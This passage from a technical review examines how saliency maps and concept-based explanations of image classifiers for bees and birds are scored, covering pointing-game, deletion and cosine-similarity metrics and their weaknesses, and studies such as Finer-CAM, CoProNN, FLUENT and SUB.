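| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

For the uniform map, every score except AUC equals the fraction of the picture that the bee fills. A share of 0.30 would therefore be higher than the uniform map's here, but no better than chance on a close-up where the bee fills 30 per cent of the frame. AUC has a chance level of 0.5 whatever the size of the bee.

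The centre map is the harder control to beat, because people tend to put their subject in the middle of a photograph. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports that, in the pointing game, always pointing at the centre hit the right object in 69.5 per cent of cases on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and in 27.7 per cent on COCO, a collection with more crowded scenes. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established saliency method, scored 68.1 per cent on PASCAL VOC with one of the networks, slightly worse than pointing at the centre. According to the paper, the game is trivial when one large object dominates the picture. This is often the case in photographs of a single bee on a flower.

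Another weakness of the share inside the mask is that it depends on the relative sizes of the pixel values as well as their order. Squaring every value in the centre map changes the 4 to 16 and leaves the ones and zeros unchanged. The share for the bee in the middle then rises from 0.58 to 0.79, while the other four scores stay the same. Pixel-level methods involve a similar choice, because they usually give each pixel three importance values, one per colour channel, which researchers then have to combine. The CLEVR-XAI study tried ten ways of combining them and reported the best result for each method and score.

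### The wild bee study

Tests of explanations on wild bees began in 2022 with the dataset and classifier of Chiaburu and colleagues. They kept the 726 photographs with outlined body parts for testing and used the rest of their collection for training and validation. The record for the published images, *iNaturalist Wild Bees* (2022), lists 30 photographs of each of 25 species, except *Bombus magnus*, which has six.

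Chiaburu describes the masks in more detail in the project's code repository, *Explanations from Humans for Humans*. The head mask includes the antennae, the thorax mask includes the legs and wings, and the abdomen mask includes the sting if it is visible. Joining the three gives a mask of the whole bee. The team also removed duplicate photographs and checked that none of the bee photographs came from the collection used to pretrain the network.

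Chiaburu and colleagues computed three kinds of saliency map for every test photograph and scored them against the masks:

| Score | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.946 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Share inside the mask | 0.298 | 0.255 | 0.317 |
| Top-k intersection | 0.332 | 0.281 | 0.355 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 0.305 | 0.259 | 0.323 |
| AUC | 0.716 | 0.667 | 0.730 |

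Integrated Gradients came first on four scores and last on the pointing game. Its last place means little, because it hit the bee in 675 of the 726 photographs, compared with 687 for the plain gradient. Each map explains the species the classifier predicted. The classifier was 78 per cent accurate, so about 160 of each method's maps explain a wrong identification.

Whether a share of about 0.3 is good depends on the area of the masks, which neither the paper nor the repository's description gives. AUC and relevance rank accuracy together give a rough estimate of that area, if the importance values on the bee and on the background follow bell curves of equal width. For all three methods the estimate is about 12 per cent of the photograph. It is based only on averages, and counting pixels in the published masks would give an exact figure. If the estimate is roughly right, a uniform map would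 put a share of 0.12 on the bee, and the methods' maps put about two to three times as much there.

The estimate also helps to explain how maps can point at the bee 94 per cent of the time and still put 70 per cent of their importance elsewhere. If the mask covers 12 per cent of the image and contains a 0.298 share of the importance, an average bee pixel has about three times the importance of an average background pixel. But there are more than seven background pixels for every bee pixel, and their small values add up. Gradient maps tend to look speckled, with some importance almost everywhere. The pointing game does not measure this spread because it uses a single pixel.

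The top-k scores are harder to reconcile with the pointing game, because they also use only the brightest pixels, and just a third of those were on the bee. If $k$ was in the hundreds or thousands, the very brightest pixels could be on the bee while most of the rest were not. Ties could also explain the difference, since a hit is very easy to get if many pixels share the highest value and the program counts a hit when any of them is on the bee. And if the bees were mostly in the middle of the frame, a centre map might have scored about as well. Chiaburu and colleagues interpret the results as good localisation at a coarse level and poor localisation at a finer one. The AUC figures support the claim that the maps favour the bee over the background, but the pointing game score of 0.94 is weak evidence without a centre map for comparison.

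Chiaburu and colleagues also ran a deletion test on the same classifier. They used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run, to get a range of predictions for each photograph and a saliency map for each prediction. From these they built maps of the pixels that were consistently important, then replaced the pixels with random values in order of importance. If the maps identify the pixels the classifier relies on, accuracy should fall faster than when pixels are replaced in random order. This happened for only a couple of species, including the violet carpenter bee, *Xylocopa violacea*. For most, including *Andrena bicolor*, following the map was no more effective than choosing pixels at random, and Chiaburu and colleagues report that it was sometimes visibly less effective.

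The maps favoured the bee, but removing their highest-ranked pixels usually did no more damage than flipping random ones. The maps may have missed what the classifier used. Random flipping may also be a stronger baseline than it sounds, because it scatters noise over the entire photograph and may spoil fine textures such as hair, while the map concentrates the same amount of noise in fewer places. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that a map can do better than chance on localisation and still fail a deletion test.

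### The animal, the trait and the difference

A map may fall on the animal, on a diagnostic trait, or on whatever separates the species from a particular lookalike. Consider three maps for a photograph of *A. bicolor*, with its orange thorax and shiny brown abdomen:

- A map on the wings is on the animal, but not on either of these traits.
- A map on the abdomen is on a diagnostic trait, because the shiny brown surface rules out *A. fulva*. It does not help with *A. flavipes*, which has the same abdomen.
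- A map on the orange hair of the thorax is on the trait that separates the bee from *A. flavipes*.

All three have a share of 1.00 inside a mask of the whole body. A body mask can therefore show when a map highlights the flower, but not whether a map that stays on the bee is useful. Scoring the three body parts separately would distinguish the abdomen from the rest, but not the orange hair from the wings, since both belong to the thorax mask. To separate those, someone would have to outline the trait itself, with a different outline for each lookalike.

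A saliency method can also be designed to score highly against a body mask. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns that a method that pushes importance towards the foreground will score well whatever the model does. For example, a program that finds insects and colours them red would get a perfect score without running the species classifier.

The structure of a classifier makes the problem worse for related species. The CLEVR-XAI study points out that an image classifier processes a picture in almost the same way for every class and separates the classes only in its last layer, so heatmaps for different classes of the same image may look very similar. The study avoided this by using a network that answers questions about computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. For a question such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, it scored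 each map against a mask of the sphere alone and against a mask of all the objects. The mask of all the objects is a weak check, like a mask of a whole bee, because it tests only whether importance falls on objects rather than the background.

### Comparing a species with its lookalikes

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Finer-CAM* that Grad-CAM and related methods do poorly on similar species because they explain the score of one class alone, and a trait that two species share raises both scores. In their example, the blue grosbeak and the grandala have similar blue bodies and differ mainly in the colour of their wings. The Grad-CAM maps for the two classes on a photograph of a blue grosbeak are nearly identical.

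Finer-CAM explains the difference between two class scores. For a target species $c$ and a similar species $d$, it replaces the score $S_c$ in Grad-CAM's calculation with

$$S_c-\gamma S_d$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Because gradients of a difference are differences of gradients, the weight on each feature map becomes

$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

The rest of Grad-CAM is unchanged, and setting $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary Grad-CAM. The method needs no photograph of the similar species because the classifier already has weights for that class.

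Suppose one feature map responds to a shiny brown abdomen and another to an orange thorax. Their weights are 1.0 and 0.8 for *A. bicolor*, and 1.0 and −0.2 for *A. flavipes*. For *A. bicolor*, Grad-CAM would highlight the abdomen most strongly. Subtracting the *A. flavipes* weights, scaled by $\gamma=0.6$ as Zhang and colleagues chose, lowers the abdomen's weight to 0.4 and raises the thorax's to 0.92, so the thorax becomes the brightest part. Subtracting the finished heatmaps instead would leave the thorax at 0.8, because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero at the end, which removes the evidence that an orange thorax counts against *A. flavipes*.

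Which trait stands out depends on the species being compared. On a photograph of an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, Grad-CAM highlighted the neck and chest, which are also yellow in similar species. The emphasis moved to the wing when the siskin was compared with the Patagonian sierra finch, to the head when it was compared with the canary, and to the back when it was compared with the bananaquit. A field guide similarly gives a different distinguishing mark for each species a bird might be confused with. For their main results, Zhang and colleagues averaged the comparisons with the three most similar classes.

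They also proposed a new deletion score, the relative confidence drop. It takes the fall in the target's probability $p^c$ and subtracts the fall in the lookalike's probability $p^d$, with stars marking the values after the highest-ranked pixels have gone:

$$\mathrm{RD}=(p^c-p^c_*)-(p^d-p^d_*)$$

Suppose a classifier gives *A. bicolor* a probability of 0.70 and *A. flavipes* 0.25. Covering the whole bee lowers these to 0.20 and 0.15, and covering only the thorax changes them to 0.30 and 0.60. An ordinary deletion test gives the whole bee a higher score, because the probability of *A. bicolor* falls by 0.50 instead of 0.40. The relative drop, which is the fall in the difference between the two probabilities, is larger for the thorax (0.75 compared with 0.40), because covering it makes the bee look more like *A. flavipes* to the classifier.

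Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two bird collections, Birds-525 and CUB-200, whose numbers refer to the species they contain. The supplement to *Finer-CAM* adds 414 species of fish from a collection called FishVista. The classifier in each case was a simple linear layer on top of CLIP, a large network pretrained on pictures and captions. Adding the comparison to Grad-CAM changed the scores as follows:

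| Collection | Deletion area (lower is better) | Relative drop, top 5% of pixels removed (higher is better) | Share inside a box around the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.079 → 0.076 | 0.174 → 0.192 | not scored |
| CUB-200 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.582 → 0.629 |
| FishVista | 0.037 → 0.039 | 0.177 → 0.193 | not scored |

The relative drop also rose on all three collections when Zhang and colleagues added the comparison to two other methods, Layer-CAM and Score-CAM. The largest gain was on fish, where Layer-CAM's relative drop rose from 0.163 to 0.196. In two of the example fish, the emphasis moved to the eye and the lip. The relative drop mostly rose with another pretrained network, DINOv2, as well, but Score-CAM's fell from 0.042 to 0.036 on Birds-525.

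Ordinary deletion scores barely changed, and on fish they got slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues argue that the whole deletion curve is meaningless for maps of small details and ignores similar classes. They are right about similar classes, as the bee example shows. But the relative drop favours Finer-CAM, because the method looks for the pixels that separate two class scores and the relative drop measures how well removing them closes the gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this for one version, which compares the target only with the classifier's second-ranked class and so optimises the relative drop directly. That version scored 0.198 on Birds-525. Comparing with the fourth-ranked class gave 0.174, the same as plain Grad-CAM.

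A higher share of importance inside the box means less on the background, but the box surrounds the whole bird, so the share doesn't show which part of the bird the map highlights. Comparing two species can raise this share without any change in what the classifier uses. If two similar shorebirds both appear on beaches, the beach raises both scores and the subtraction removes it from the map, but the classifier may still use the beach to rule out woodland birds. A correct comparison can also lower the share. If *A. bicolor* sits on bellflowers and *A. flavipes* does not, the map should highlight the petals, and the share inside the bee would fall.

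Finer-CAM therefore targets the differences between lookalike species, but these scores do not show that it finds the differences an expert would name. To examine this, Zhang and colleagues used the trait labels in CUB-200 to select the three traits that differed most between a species and its nearest lookalike. They located each trait by entering its name into CLIP, then compared the result with the classifier's map. In one of their two examples, the classifier's map fell mainly on the crest, one of the three traits. The check is promising, but two examples are few, and the reference map also comes from a neural network. The supplement also reports that when the classifier names the wrong species, Finer-CAM, like Grad-CAM, often highlights large areas away from the animal.

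### Faithfulness and localisation side by side

Studies seldom test both the faithfulness and the localisation of the same maps in enough detail to compare the results. An exception is *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026), which examines whether learning from written descriptions changes how a classifier recognises birds. Kibria and Lafond used the 11,788 photographs in CUB-200, which come with an outline of each bird and the positions of 15 body parts such as the beak, nape and tail.

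One version of a vision transformer first learned to name the species, and another version of the same network first learned to produce captions like "a brown belly, a black crown, and a black beak". The captions mentioned neither the species nor the background. Both versions then got the same amount of further training in naming species and reached similar accuracy, 85.7 per cent for the one trained only on species names and 84.7 per cent for the one that started with captions.

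Kibria and Lafond made saliency maps with two methods and scored them in five ways. Attention rollout traces each patch's influence on the final output by multiplying together the network's attention weights, which govern how much each patch of the picture draws on the others. The gradient-weighted version also accounts for how those weights affect the species' score. The first two scores come from deletion tests, one removing the highest-ranked patches first and the other the lowest-ranked. The third is the fraction of importance that falls on the background, outside the mask. The fourth, keypoint emphasis, divides the average importance around the 15 marked parts by the average on the rest of the bird, so an even spread over the bird scores 1. The fifth, earth mover's distance, measures how far the importance would have to move to match a map of the marked parts.

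| Score | Gradient-weighted: labels only | Gradient-weighted: captions first | Rollout: labels only | Rollout: captions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area, highest-ranked first (lower is better) | 0.176 | 0.133 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| Deletion area, lowest-ranked first (higher is better) | 0.772 | 0.705 | 0.782 | 0.714 |
| Importance on the background (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.564 |
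| Keypoint emphasis (higher is better) | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.133 |

Starting with captions improved all three localisation scores and one of the two faithfulness scores, but made the other worse. Kibria and Lafond found the same pattern with a larger transformer, and with cats and dogs from the Oxford-IIIT Pet collection. For the pet images, they had no marked body parts and used only the background and deletion scores. They conclude that captions lead the network to depend on a smaller set of meaningful regions.

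The caption version lost confidence faster whether the important or the unimportant patches were deleted first, so the deletion results may simply reflect greater sensitivity to missing patches. The difference between the areas under the two deletion curves partly corrects for this, because a good map should make the area small when important patches go first and large when unimportant ones do. With captions, this difference shrank on the birds, from 0.595 to 0.572 for the gradient-weighted maps and from 0.662 to 0.624 for rollout. It grew on the pets, from 0.400 to 0.445 and from 0.473 to 0.494, respectively. By this measure, better localisation went with better faithfulness on the pets and slightly worse faithfulness on the birds. Deleting patches in random order would measure each network's sensitivity more directly.

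The same figures also allow a comparison of the two saliency methods on one network, which is closer to the choice a biologist faces. In all six comparisons, covering both kinds of training on the birds, the pets and the larger transformer, the method that put less importance on the background also did better on both deletion scores. That method was rollout on the pets and with the smaller transformer on birds, and the gradient-weighted method with the larger transformer. Six comparisons of only two methods are not much evidence, and this agreement between faithfulness and localisation did not extend to the parts of the bird. With the smaller transformer, rollout did better on both deletion scores and on the background, but its keypoint emphasis was lower.

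Even the best average keypoint score in the table, 1.22, means that the areas around the marked parts were only 22 per cent brighter than the rest of the bird. The 15 parts are also the same for every species, so a beak counts as a marked part whether or not it helps to identify the bird. In every column, more than half of the importance fell on the background.

Attention rollout is also limited for species identification because it does not use the score of any class. It produces the same map for a bird whether the map is meant to explain why the network predicted one species or why it did not predict a lookalike, so it cannot show what distinguishes the two species. Yet with the smaller transformer, it beat the class-specific method on both deletion tests and put more of its importance on the bird.

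## Do concept explanations name the right traits?

A concept explanation names traits, so an entomologist can compare them with the diagnostic traits of the species. Researchers have done this for bees and birds, and the scores often look good. But several of these tests use the same correct answer for every photograph of a species, so a program can score well by recognising the species and listing its traits.

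### How a trait gets its score

The methods compared in the 2024 bee test, TCAV, IBD and CoProNN, all use a classifier's activations, which are the numbers a layer of the network outputs for a picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

To score "fuzzy orange" for *A. bicolor*, a tester collects pictures of fuzzy orange things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the fuzzy orange pictures, is the concept activation vector $v$. The tester asks whether a small step in that direction would raise the species' score:

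$$S(x)=\nabla h_c(a)\cdot v$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations for photograph $x$, and $h_c$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the score of species $c$. Suppose the layer has only two activations, the gradient is (2, −1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more fuzzy orange would raise the species score. The TCAV score is the fraction of the species' photographs with a positive sensitivity. If 24 of 30 photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8, however small the sensitivities are.

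Any set of pictures gives a direction, though it may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a trait only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. For similar traits, such as orange and yellow hair, the tester can train the linear classifier to separate one trait from the other instead of from random pictures.

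IBD, or Interpretable Basis Decomposition, works on the last layer, where the score of a class is a weighted sum of the activations. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, split the weights $w_c$ into parts that have names and a remainder $r$ that has none:

$$w_c=s_1q_1+\dots+s_nq_n+r$$

Each $q_i$ is the direction of one concept, and each $s_i$ is a positive number. The method adds concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one that shrinks the remainder most. For a particular photograph, concept $i$ contributes $s_i\,q_i\cdot a$ to the class score. When a network labelled one picture a living room, the wall contributed 24.8 per cent of the score, the sofa 9.3 per cent and the table 6.25 per cent, while 40.2 per cent did not come from any named concept. Reporting that last figure is useful because readers can see how much of the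 score the explanation leaves out.

CoProNN compares the photograph with computer-generated examples of each trait. Chiaburu and colleagues typed prompts such as "smooth shiny dark brown bee" into Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text. They ran the generated images and a set of random photographs through the trained classifier and stored the activations. For a new bee, CoProNN finds the $k$ stored images with the closest activations, and a trait's score is its share of them:

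$$p_j=\frac{n_j}{k}$$

The bee experiment used the $k=18$ nearest images and averaged the scores over 100 sets of 30 random photographs. If 15 of the 18 nearest images show shiny brown bees, 2 show fuzzy orange ones and 1 is random, the scores are 0.83 for brown, 0.11 for orange and 0 for yellow with stripes.

TCAV and IBD use the part of the network that turns activations into a species' score, but CoProNN does not. Randomizing the weights of the classifier's last layer would change the predicted species but not CoProNN's trait scores. CoProNN can therefore show that the network represents a bee much as it represents pictures of shiny brown bees, but not that this resemblance produced the label.

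### Five bees and three traits

Chiaburu and colleagues used 7,595 photographs of the three mining bees and two bumblebees, *Bombus lucorum* and *B. pratorum*. They cut the bees out of their backgrounds with an automatic segmenter before training the classifier, which identified the right species in 85 per cent of the test photographs. With the background removed, the classifier could not use a shortcut like the bellflower, but it could still use wings or body shape instead of the entomologist's traits.

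TCAV normally gives one score for a whole class. To get a score for each photograph, Chiaburu and colleagues counted how often the sensitivity was positive over 30 sets of random pictures. For IBD, they divided each trait's contribution by the class score. They then compared the three trait scores $p$ with the species' answer vector $t$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(p,t)=\frac{\sum_j p_jt_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j t_j^2}}$$

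When no scores are negative, the similarity ranges from 0 to 1, and it is 1 when the scores are in the same proportions as the answer. Chiaburu and colleagues chose this measure because the methods use different scales. TCAV can give every trait a score of 1, whereas CoProNN's scores must add up to 1. In the example with 15 brown and 2 orange neighbours, the similarity to the *A. bicolor* vector [1, 0, 1] is 0.79.

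Each vector below gives the values for fuzzy orange, fuzzy yellow with black stripes, and smooth shiny dark brown, in that order. The last column and the bottom row follow from the formula and the published results but do not appear in the CoProNN paper. The last column shows the score for an explainer that gives all three traits equal weight for every bee.

| Species | Answer | CoProNN | TCAV | IBD | Equal weights |
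|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A. bicolor* | [1, 0, 1] | 0.783 | 0.714 | 0.660 | 0.816 |
| *A. flavipes* | [0, 0, 1] | 0.993 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| *A. fulva* | [1, 0, 0] | 0.737 | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.577 |
| *B. lucorum* | [0, 1, 0] | 0.793 | 0.655 | 0.764 | 0.577 |
| *B. pratorum* | [1, 1, 0] | 0.764 | 0.588 | 0.660 | 0.816 |
| Average | | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

CoProNN beat TCAV and IBD on four of the five species and came last on *A. fulva*. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that CoProNN confidently named only one trait for the two bees that need two. This follows from making the traits compete for the same 18 neighbours. They suggest testing each trait separately against the random pictures. They also tried separate comparisons for colour and texture, which did worse.

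The same methods had a much easier task with five animals from ImageNet: cheetah, garter snake, tiger, mud turtle and zebra. CoProNN scored at least 0.918 on every animal and IBD at least 0.953. TCAV scored poorly, from 0.071 for the zebra to 0.510 for the snake. Giving all five traits equal weight would score 0.447, because only one is right for each animal.

These animals are easier to explain partly because each has a unique trait, such as "white animal with black stripes" for the zebra and "reptile with chequered shell" for the turtle. Anyone who can tell the animals apart can also name the correct trait, so the test is close to a second test of classification. The bees share traits, so an explainer has to combine those traits correctly.

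TCAV's similarity on the ImageNet animals also hardly varied between photographs of the same animal, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for all five. This would happen if Chiaburu and colleagues applied TCAV at the last layer before the class scores. There, $h_c$ is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same list of weights for every photograph. The trait scores would then depend on which class TCAV was explaining, not on the individual animal.

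### An explainer that ignores the photograph

Giving all three traits equal weight uses no information about the bee, but it scores higher than all three methods on *A. bicolor* and *B. pratorum* because two of the three traits are correct for these species. Equal weighting loses only a little for including the wrong trait, while an explanation that names only one correct trait scores 0.707.

IBD seems to have picked out only one of the two correct traits for each two-trait bee. Its average and standard deviation were 0.66 and 0.254 for both bees, as they would be if IBD gave weight to just one correct trait on each of the 30 test photographs, with the right sign on 29 and the wrong sign on the remaining photograph. IBD prefers explanations with few concepts, so it would often stop at one.

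An explanation can get a respectable score even when it ranks the wrong trait first. TCAV scored 0.588 for *B. pratorum* even though it ranked shiny brown highest, and shiny brown is the only one of the three traits that this bumblebee lacks. An explanation can also lose points for correctly giving a weaker trait less weight. Chiaburu and colleagues describe the orange tip of *B. pratorum*'s abdomen as a weaker trait than its yellow and black stripes, but the answer vector gives both a 1. An explanation that weighted the stripes four times as heavily as the tip would score 0.86.

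Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the scores. Suppose 17 of CoProNN's 18 neighbours for an *A. flavipes* are random photographs and the other is a shiny brown bee. CoProNN has found almost no sign of any trait, but the similarity is a perfect 1 because the only trait with any weight is the right one. An IBD explanation can also get a perfect 1 when the named traits account for only 2 per cent of the class score and the remainder for 98 per cent.

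On the one-trait bees, all three methods beat equal weights, and CoProNN's average of 0.81 is clearly above 0.67. No fixed set of weights could average more than 0.68 on these five species, so CoProNN's scores must depend partly on the bee. Part of its lead may come from tuning, since Chiaburu and colleagues chose $k=18$ because it gave the highest cosine similarity on the training and validation photographs.

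A more demanding comparison is with a program that takes the classifier's label and outputs the answer vector for that species. The classifier was right on 85 per cent of the test photographs, and the program would score 1 on each of those, so it would average at least 0.85, more than any of the three methods. Misclassified photographs would often score above 0 too, since labelling an *A. bicolor* as *A. flavipes* still gives 0.707.

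An explainer can get a near-perfect score for some animals even if it gives the same answer every time. Chiaburu and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with ready-made pictures of general patterns (striped, dotted and chequered). CoProNN scored 0.998 on the zebra and 0.997 on the tiger, but only 0.121 on the cheetah. They note that it ranked "striped" highest for every animal, including the turtle.

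### Expert rules for three groups of bees

Mirhaji and colleagues tested FLUENT, their method for choosing the expert rule that best fits a photograph. For the bees, the rules use four traits: a fuzzy body, dense hair on the hind legs, pollen on those legs, and a green head and thorax. A bumblebee has a fuzzy body but no dense hair on the hind legs, while a hairy-leg bee has both. A green metallic sweat bee has the green colour and the pollen, but no fuzzy body or dense leg hair.

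FLUENT builds its group classifier and trait detectors on a network pretrained on other images. It then asks how likely their outputs would be if each rule were true. The bee rules only require or forbid single traits, so the score of a rule $r$ is

$$w(r)=P(\hat\ell\mid\ell_r)\prod_{i\in r}P(\hat c_i\mid c_i)\,P(c_i)$$

Here $\hat\ell$ is the predicted group and $\ell_r$ is the group the rule belongs to. For each trait in the rule, $c_i$ is the state the rule requires and $\hat c_i$ is the state the detector reported. The first factor accounts for mistakes by the classifier, and the others account for mistakes by the detectors and for how common each trait is. FLUENT picks the rule with the highest score and reports that rule's share of the total score as a confidence.

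Suppose the classifier calls a photograph a bumblebee, as it does for 95 per cent of bumblebees and 3 per cent of hairy-leg bees. The detectors are right 95 per cent of the time and report both a fuzzy body and dense leg hair. Two-thirds of all the bees have fuzzy bodies and one-third have dense leg hair. The bumblebee rule scores 0.95 × (0.95 × 2/3) × (0.05 × 2/3), or about 0.020, and the hairy-leg rule scores 0.03 × (0.95 × 2/3) × (0.95 × 1/3), or about 0.006. FLUENT keeps the bumblebee rule with a confidence of about 0.77 and treats the leg-hair report as an error. If the classifier misidentified more than 10 per cent of hairy-leg bees as bumblebees, FLUENT would keep the hairy-leg rule instead.

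Mirhaji and colleagues ran the method on 600 field photographs with 12 pretrained networks. Agreement with the correct rule ranged from 43.8 to 98.2 per cent. These five networks cover the range:

| Pretrained network | Correct group (%) | Average accuracy of the trait detectors (%) | Correct rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, larger training set | 99.7 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 99.7 | 96.4 | 85.8 |
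| ResNet-50, standard training | 91.2 | 85.5 | 87.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.7 | 87.0 | 62.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2, pretrained without labels | 63.3 | 68.3 | 43.8 |

Each group has exactly one rule, so anyone who knows the predicted group can look up its rule. This lookup would be correct exactly as often as the classifier, so the "correct group" column also gives the lookup's accuracy. The lookup is more accurate than FLUENT on all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. With ConvNeXt V2, FLUENT chose a rule that contradicted the classifier's label on 83 photographs, and the counts imply that the label was right on all 83.

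Some of those 83 rules may still describe the photograph better than the official answer. Mirhaji and colleagues gave all the bees in a group the same trait list and did not check which traits were visible in each picture. They point out that a leg may be hidden and that pollen loads vary. If a sweat bee carries no pollen, a detector that reports none is right, but its report counts against the rule that the test treats as correct.

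They also found overlaps in the data. All 600 test photographs were among the 8,125 used to estimate how often the classifier makes mistakes, and 447 of them appear to come from the same observations as training photographs. Of the 577 test items for the trait detectors, 21 came from images also in the training set for the same trait. The ResNet-152 classifier was right on 73.1 per cent of the full 8,125 photographs, compared with 84.7 per cent of the 600. Mirhaji and colleagues therefore do not claim that the results would hold for new observations. They also ran each configuration only once.

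FLUENT's other test avoids the lookup by giving each class two rules. It uses computer-made pictures of 16 abstract patterns, sorted into three invented classes. The label narrows the choice to two rules, and a network can only choose reliably between them by using the patterns in the picture. The best network chose the correct rule 96.7 per cent of the time. The version of ConvNeXt V2 pretrained without labels named the class correctly in more than 94 per cent of pictures, but its pattern detectors were barely better than guessing, at 56.9 per cent, so it found the correct rule only 54.0 per cent of the time.

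### Reading the traits off the label

A class template assigns the same traits to every image of a species. A test that uses one cannot distinguish an explainer that detects traits in the image from one that looks them up by predicted species, because both give the same answer whenever the prediction is right. A lookup adds no information to the species name. If the classifier mistakes an *A. fulva* for an *A. flavipes*, the lookup reports the shiny brown abdomen of *A. flavipes*, which makes the error more convincing.

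Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, described this problem for a program that writes a sentence justifying a bird's label, for example by pointing out a cardinal's red beak and black face. They want the traits it mentions to distinguish the species and be visible in the image. These aims can conflict because, if most cardinals have a red beak, the program may learn to mention one "without even looking at the image".

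As a remedy, Hendricks and colleagues added a second network that checks the sentences. The program writes 100 candidate explanations, and another model searches the photograph for the feature each phrase describes, such as "black face". The checker then scores how well the phrases and regions match. Hendricks and colleagues trained it on true descriptions paired with false ones, which they made by swapping a detail, such as changing "yellow belly" to "yellow beak". This makes the sentences more accurate about the bird but does not make them faithful to the classifier. Hendricks and colleagues say they want rationalisations, which give evidence for a decision, rather than accounts of what happens inside the classifier.

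Testing directly whether a model looks up traits by species, instead of detecting them in the image, requires birds whose traits do not match their species. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 such images for *SUB*, including blue jays with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. The set covers 32 substituted traits and 33 species from CUB-200, the bird collection used in the localisation studies. An automatic checker and then human judges removed images in which the new trait was missing or the rest of the bird had changed too much.

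Bader and colleagues used these images to test concept bottleneck models. Such a model predicts a list of traits and then predicts the species from that list alone, so its explanation is part of the calculation. In the usual training, all images of a species have the same trait list. A network can then learn to recognise a blue jay by any means and output the blue jay's traits. Bader and colleagues found this with the yellow-crowned jay, for which the model predicted the ordinary blue jay's full list.

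| Model | Same kinds of trait on ordinary CUB photographs (%) | New trait detected (%) | Old trait reported absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, one list per species | 95.9 | 40.8 | 51.6 |
| Standard bottleneck, labels for each image | 81.6 | 32.8 | 73.6 |
| Separate network for each trait | 78.3 | 0.4 | 100.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 77.9 | 45.7 | 87.2 |

People chose the new trait 94.0 per cent of the time, so the change was easy to see. No model reached 50 per cent, the rate expected from random yes-or-no answers. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer traits from the species. The evidence is strongest for the standard bottleneck with one trait list per species, which still reported the old trait in 48.4 per cent of cases after it was gone. The separate networks detected almost no new traits and never reported an old one, which looks more like defaulting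 to "absent" than inferring traits from the species.

The model trained with labels for each image reported the old trait less often, but it was also worse at detecting the new one. Large models trained on pictures and captions did better relative to chance. They chose among several options for each body part, so random guessing would have been right 9.3 per cent of the time. The best of them, EVA-CLIP, found the new trait in 46.8 per cent of cases but still chose the old one in 22.4 per cent.

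The standard bottleneck scored 95.9 per cent on ordinary photographs but 40.8 per cent on altered ones, so any test that uses only ordinary photographs may be misleading. Real blue jays have blue crowns, so a model that infers "blue crown" from the species will usually give the same answer as one that looks at the crown.

### Are the named traits visible, and in the right place?

Without altering the birds, a tester can at least check each explanation against the individual photograph. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, did this for post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add a trait layer to an already trained network. They found a concept vector for each trait much as TCAV does, using 100 pictures with the trait and 100 without. The model measures how far a photograph's activations point along each of 112 such vectors, and a final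 layer combines these values into scores for the 200 species in CUB-200.

Adding the trait layer changes the classifier, so the explanations apply only to the new model. That model identified 59.1 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 75.4 per cent for the original network.

Aysel and colleagues define the importance of trait $j$ in photograph $i$ as $\theta_{jk}\hat u_{ij}$, where $\hat u_{ij}$ is the trait's value in the photograph and $\theta_{jk}$ is its weight for the predicted species $k$. Their concept existence metric takes the most important traits and counts how many of them the annotators marked as present in that photograph:

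| Traits counted | All test photographs (%) | Correctly identified birds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most important trait | 49.3 | 55.4 |
| Top three | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Top five | 41.2 | 45.8 |

For an American redstart with a black throat, the explanation ranked "white throat" as the most important trait and also included "black throat" in the top five. When Aysel and colleagues ranked the traits by their values $\hat u_{ij}$ alone, the top trait was present in 84.3 per cent of photographs. So the trait layer was fairly good at finding a trait the bird had, and most of the mismatch arose when the model multiplied the values by the species weights.

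Some of the mismatches may be legitimate. If white throat has a negative weight for the American redstart and a strongly negative value in the photograph, the product is positive and counts in favour of the redstart. The trait then matters because it is absent, like the missing leg hair in the bumblebee rule. The existence metric counts every such case as an error. An explanation that lists only "white throat" is still misleading, but the fault would be in the wording, not the calculation.

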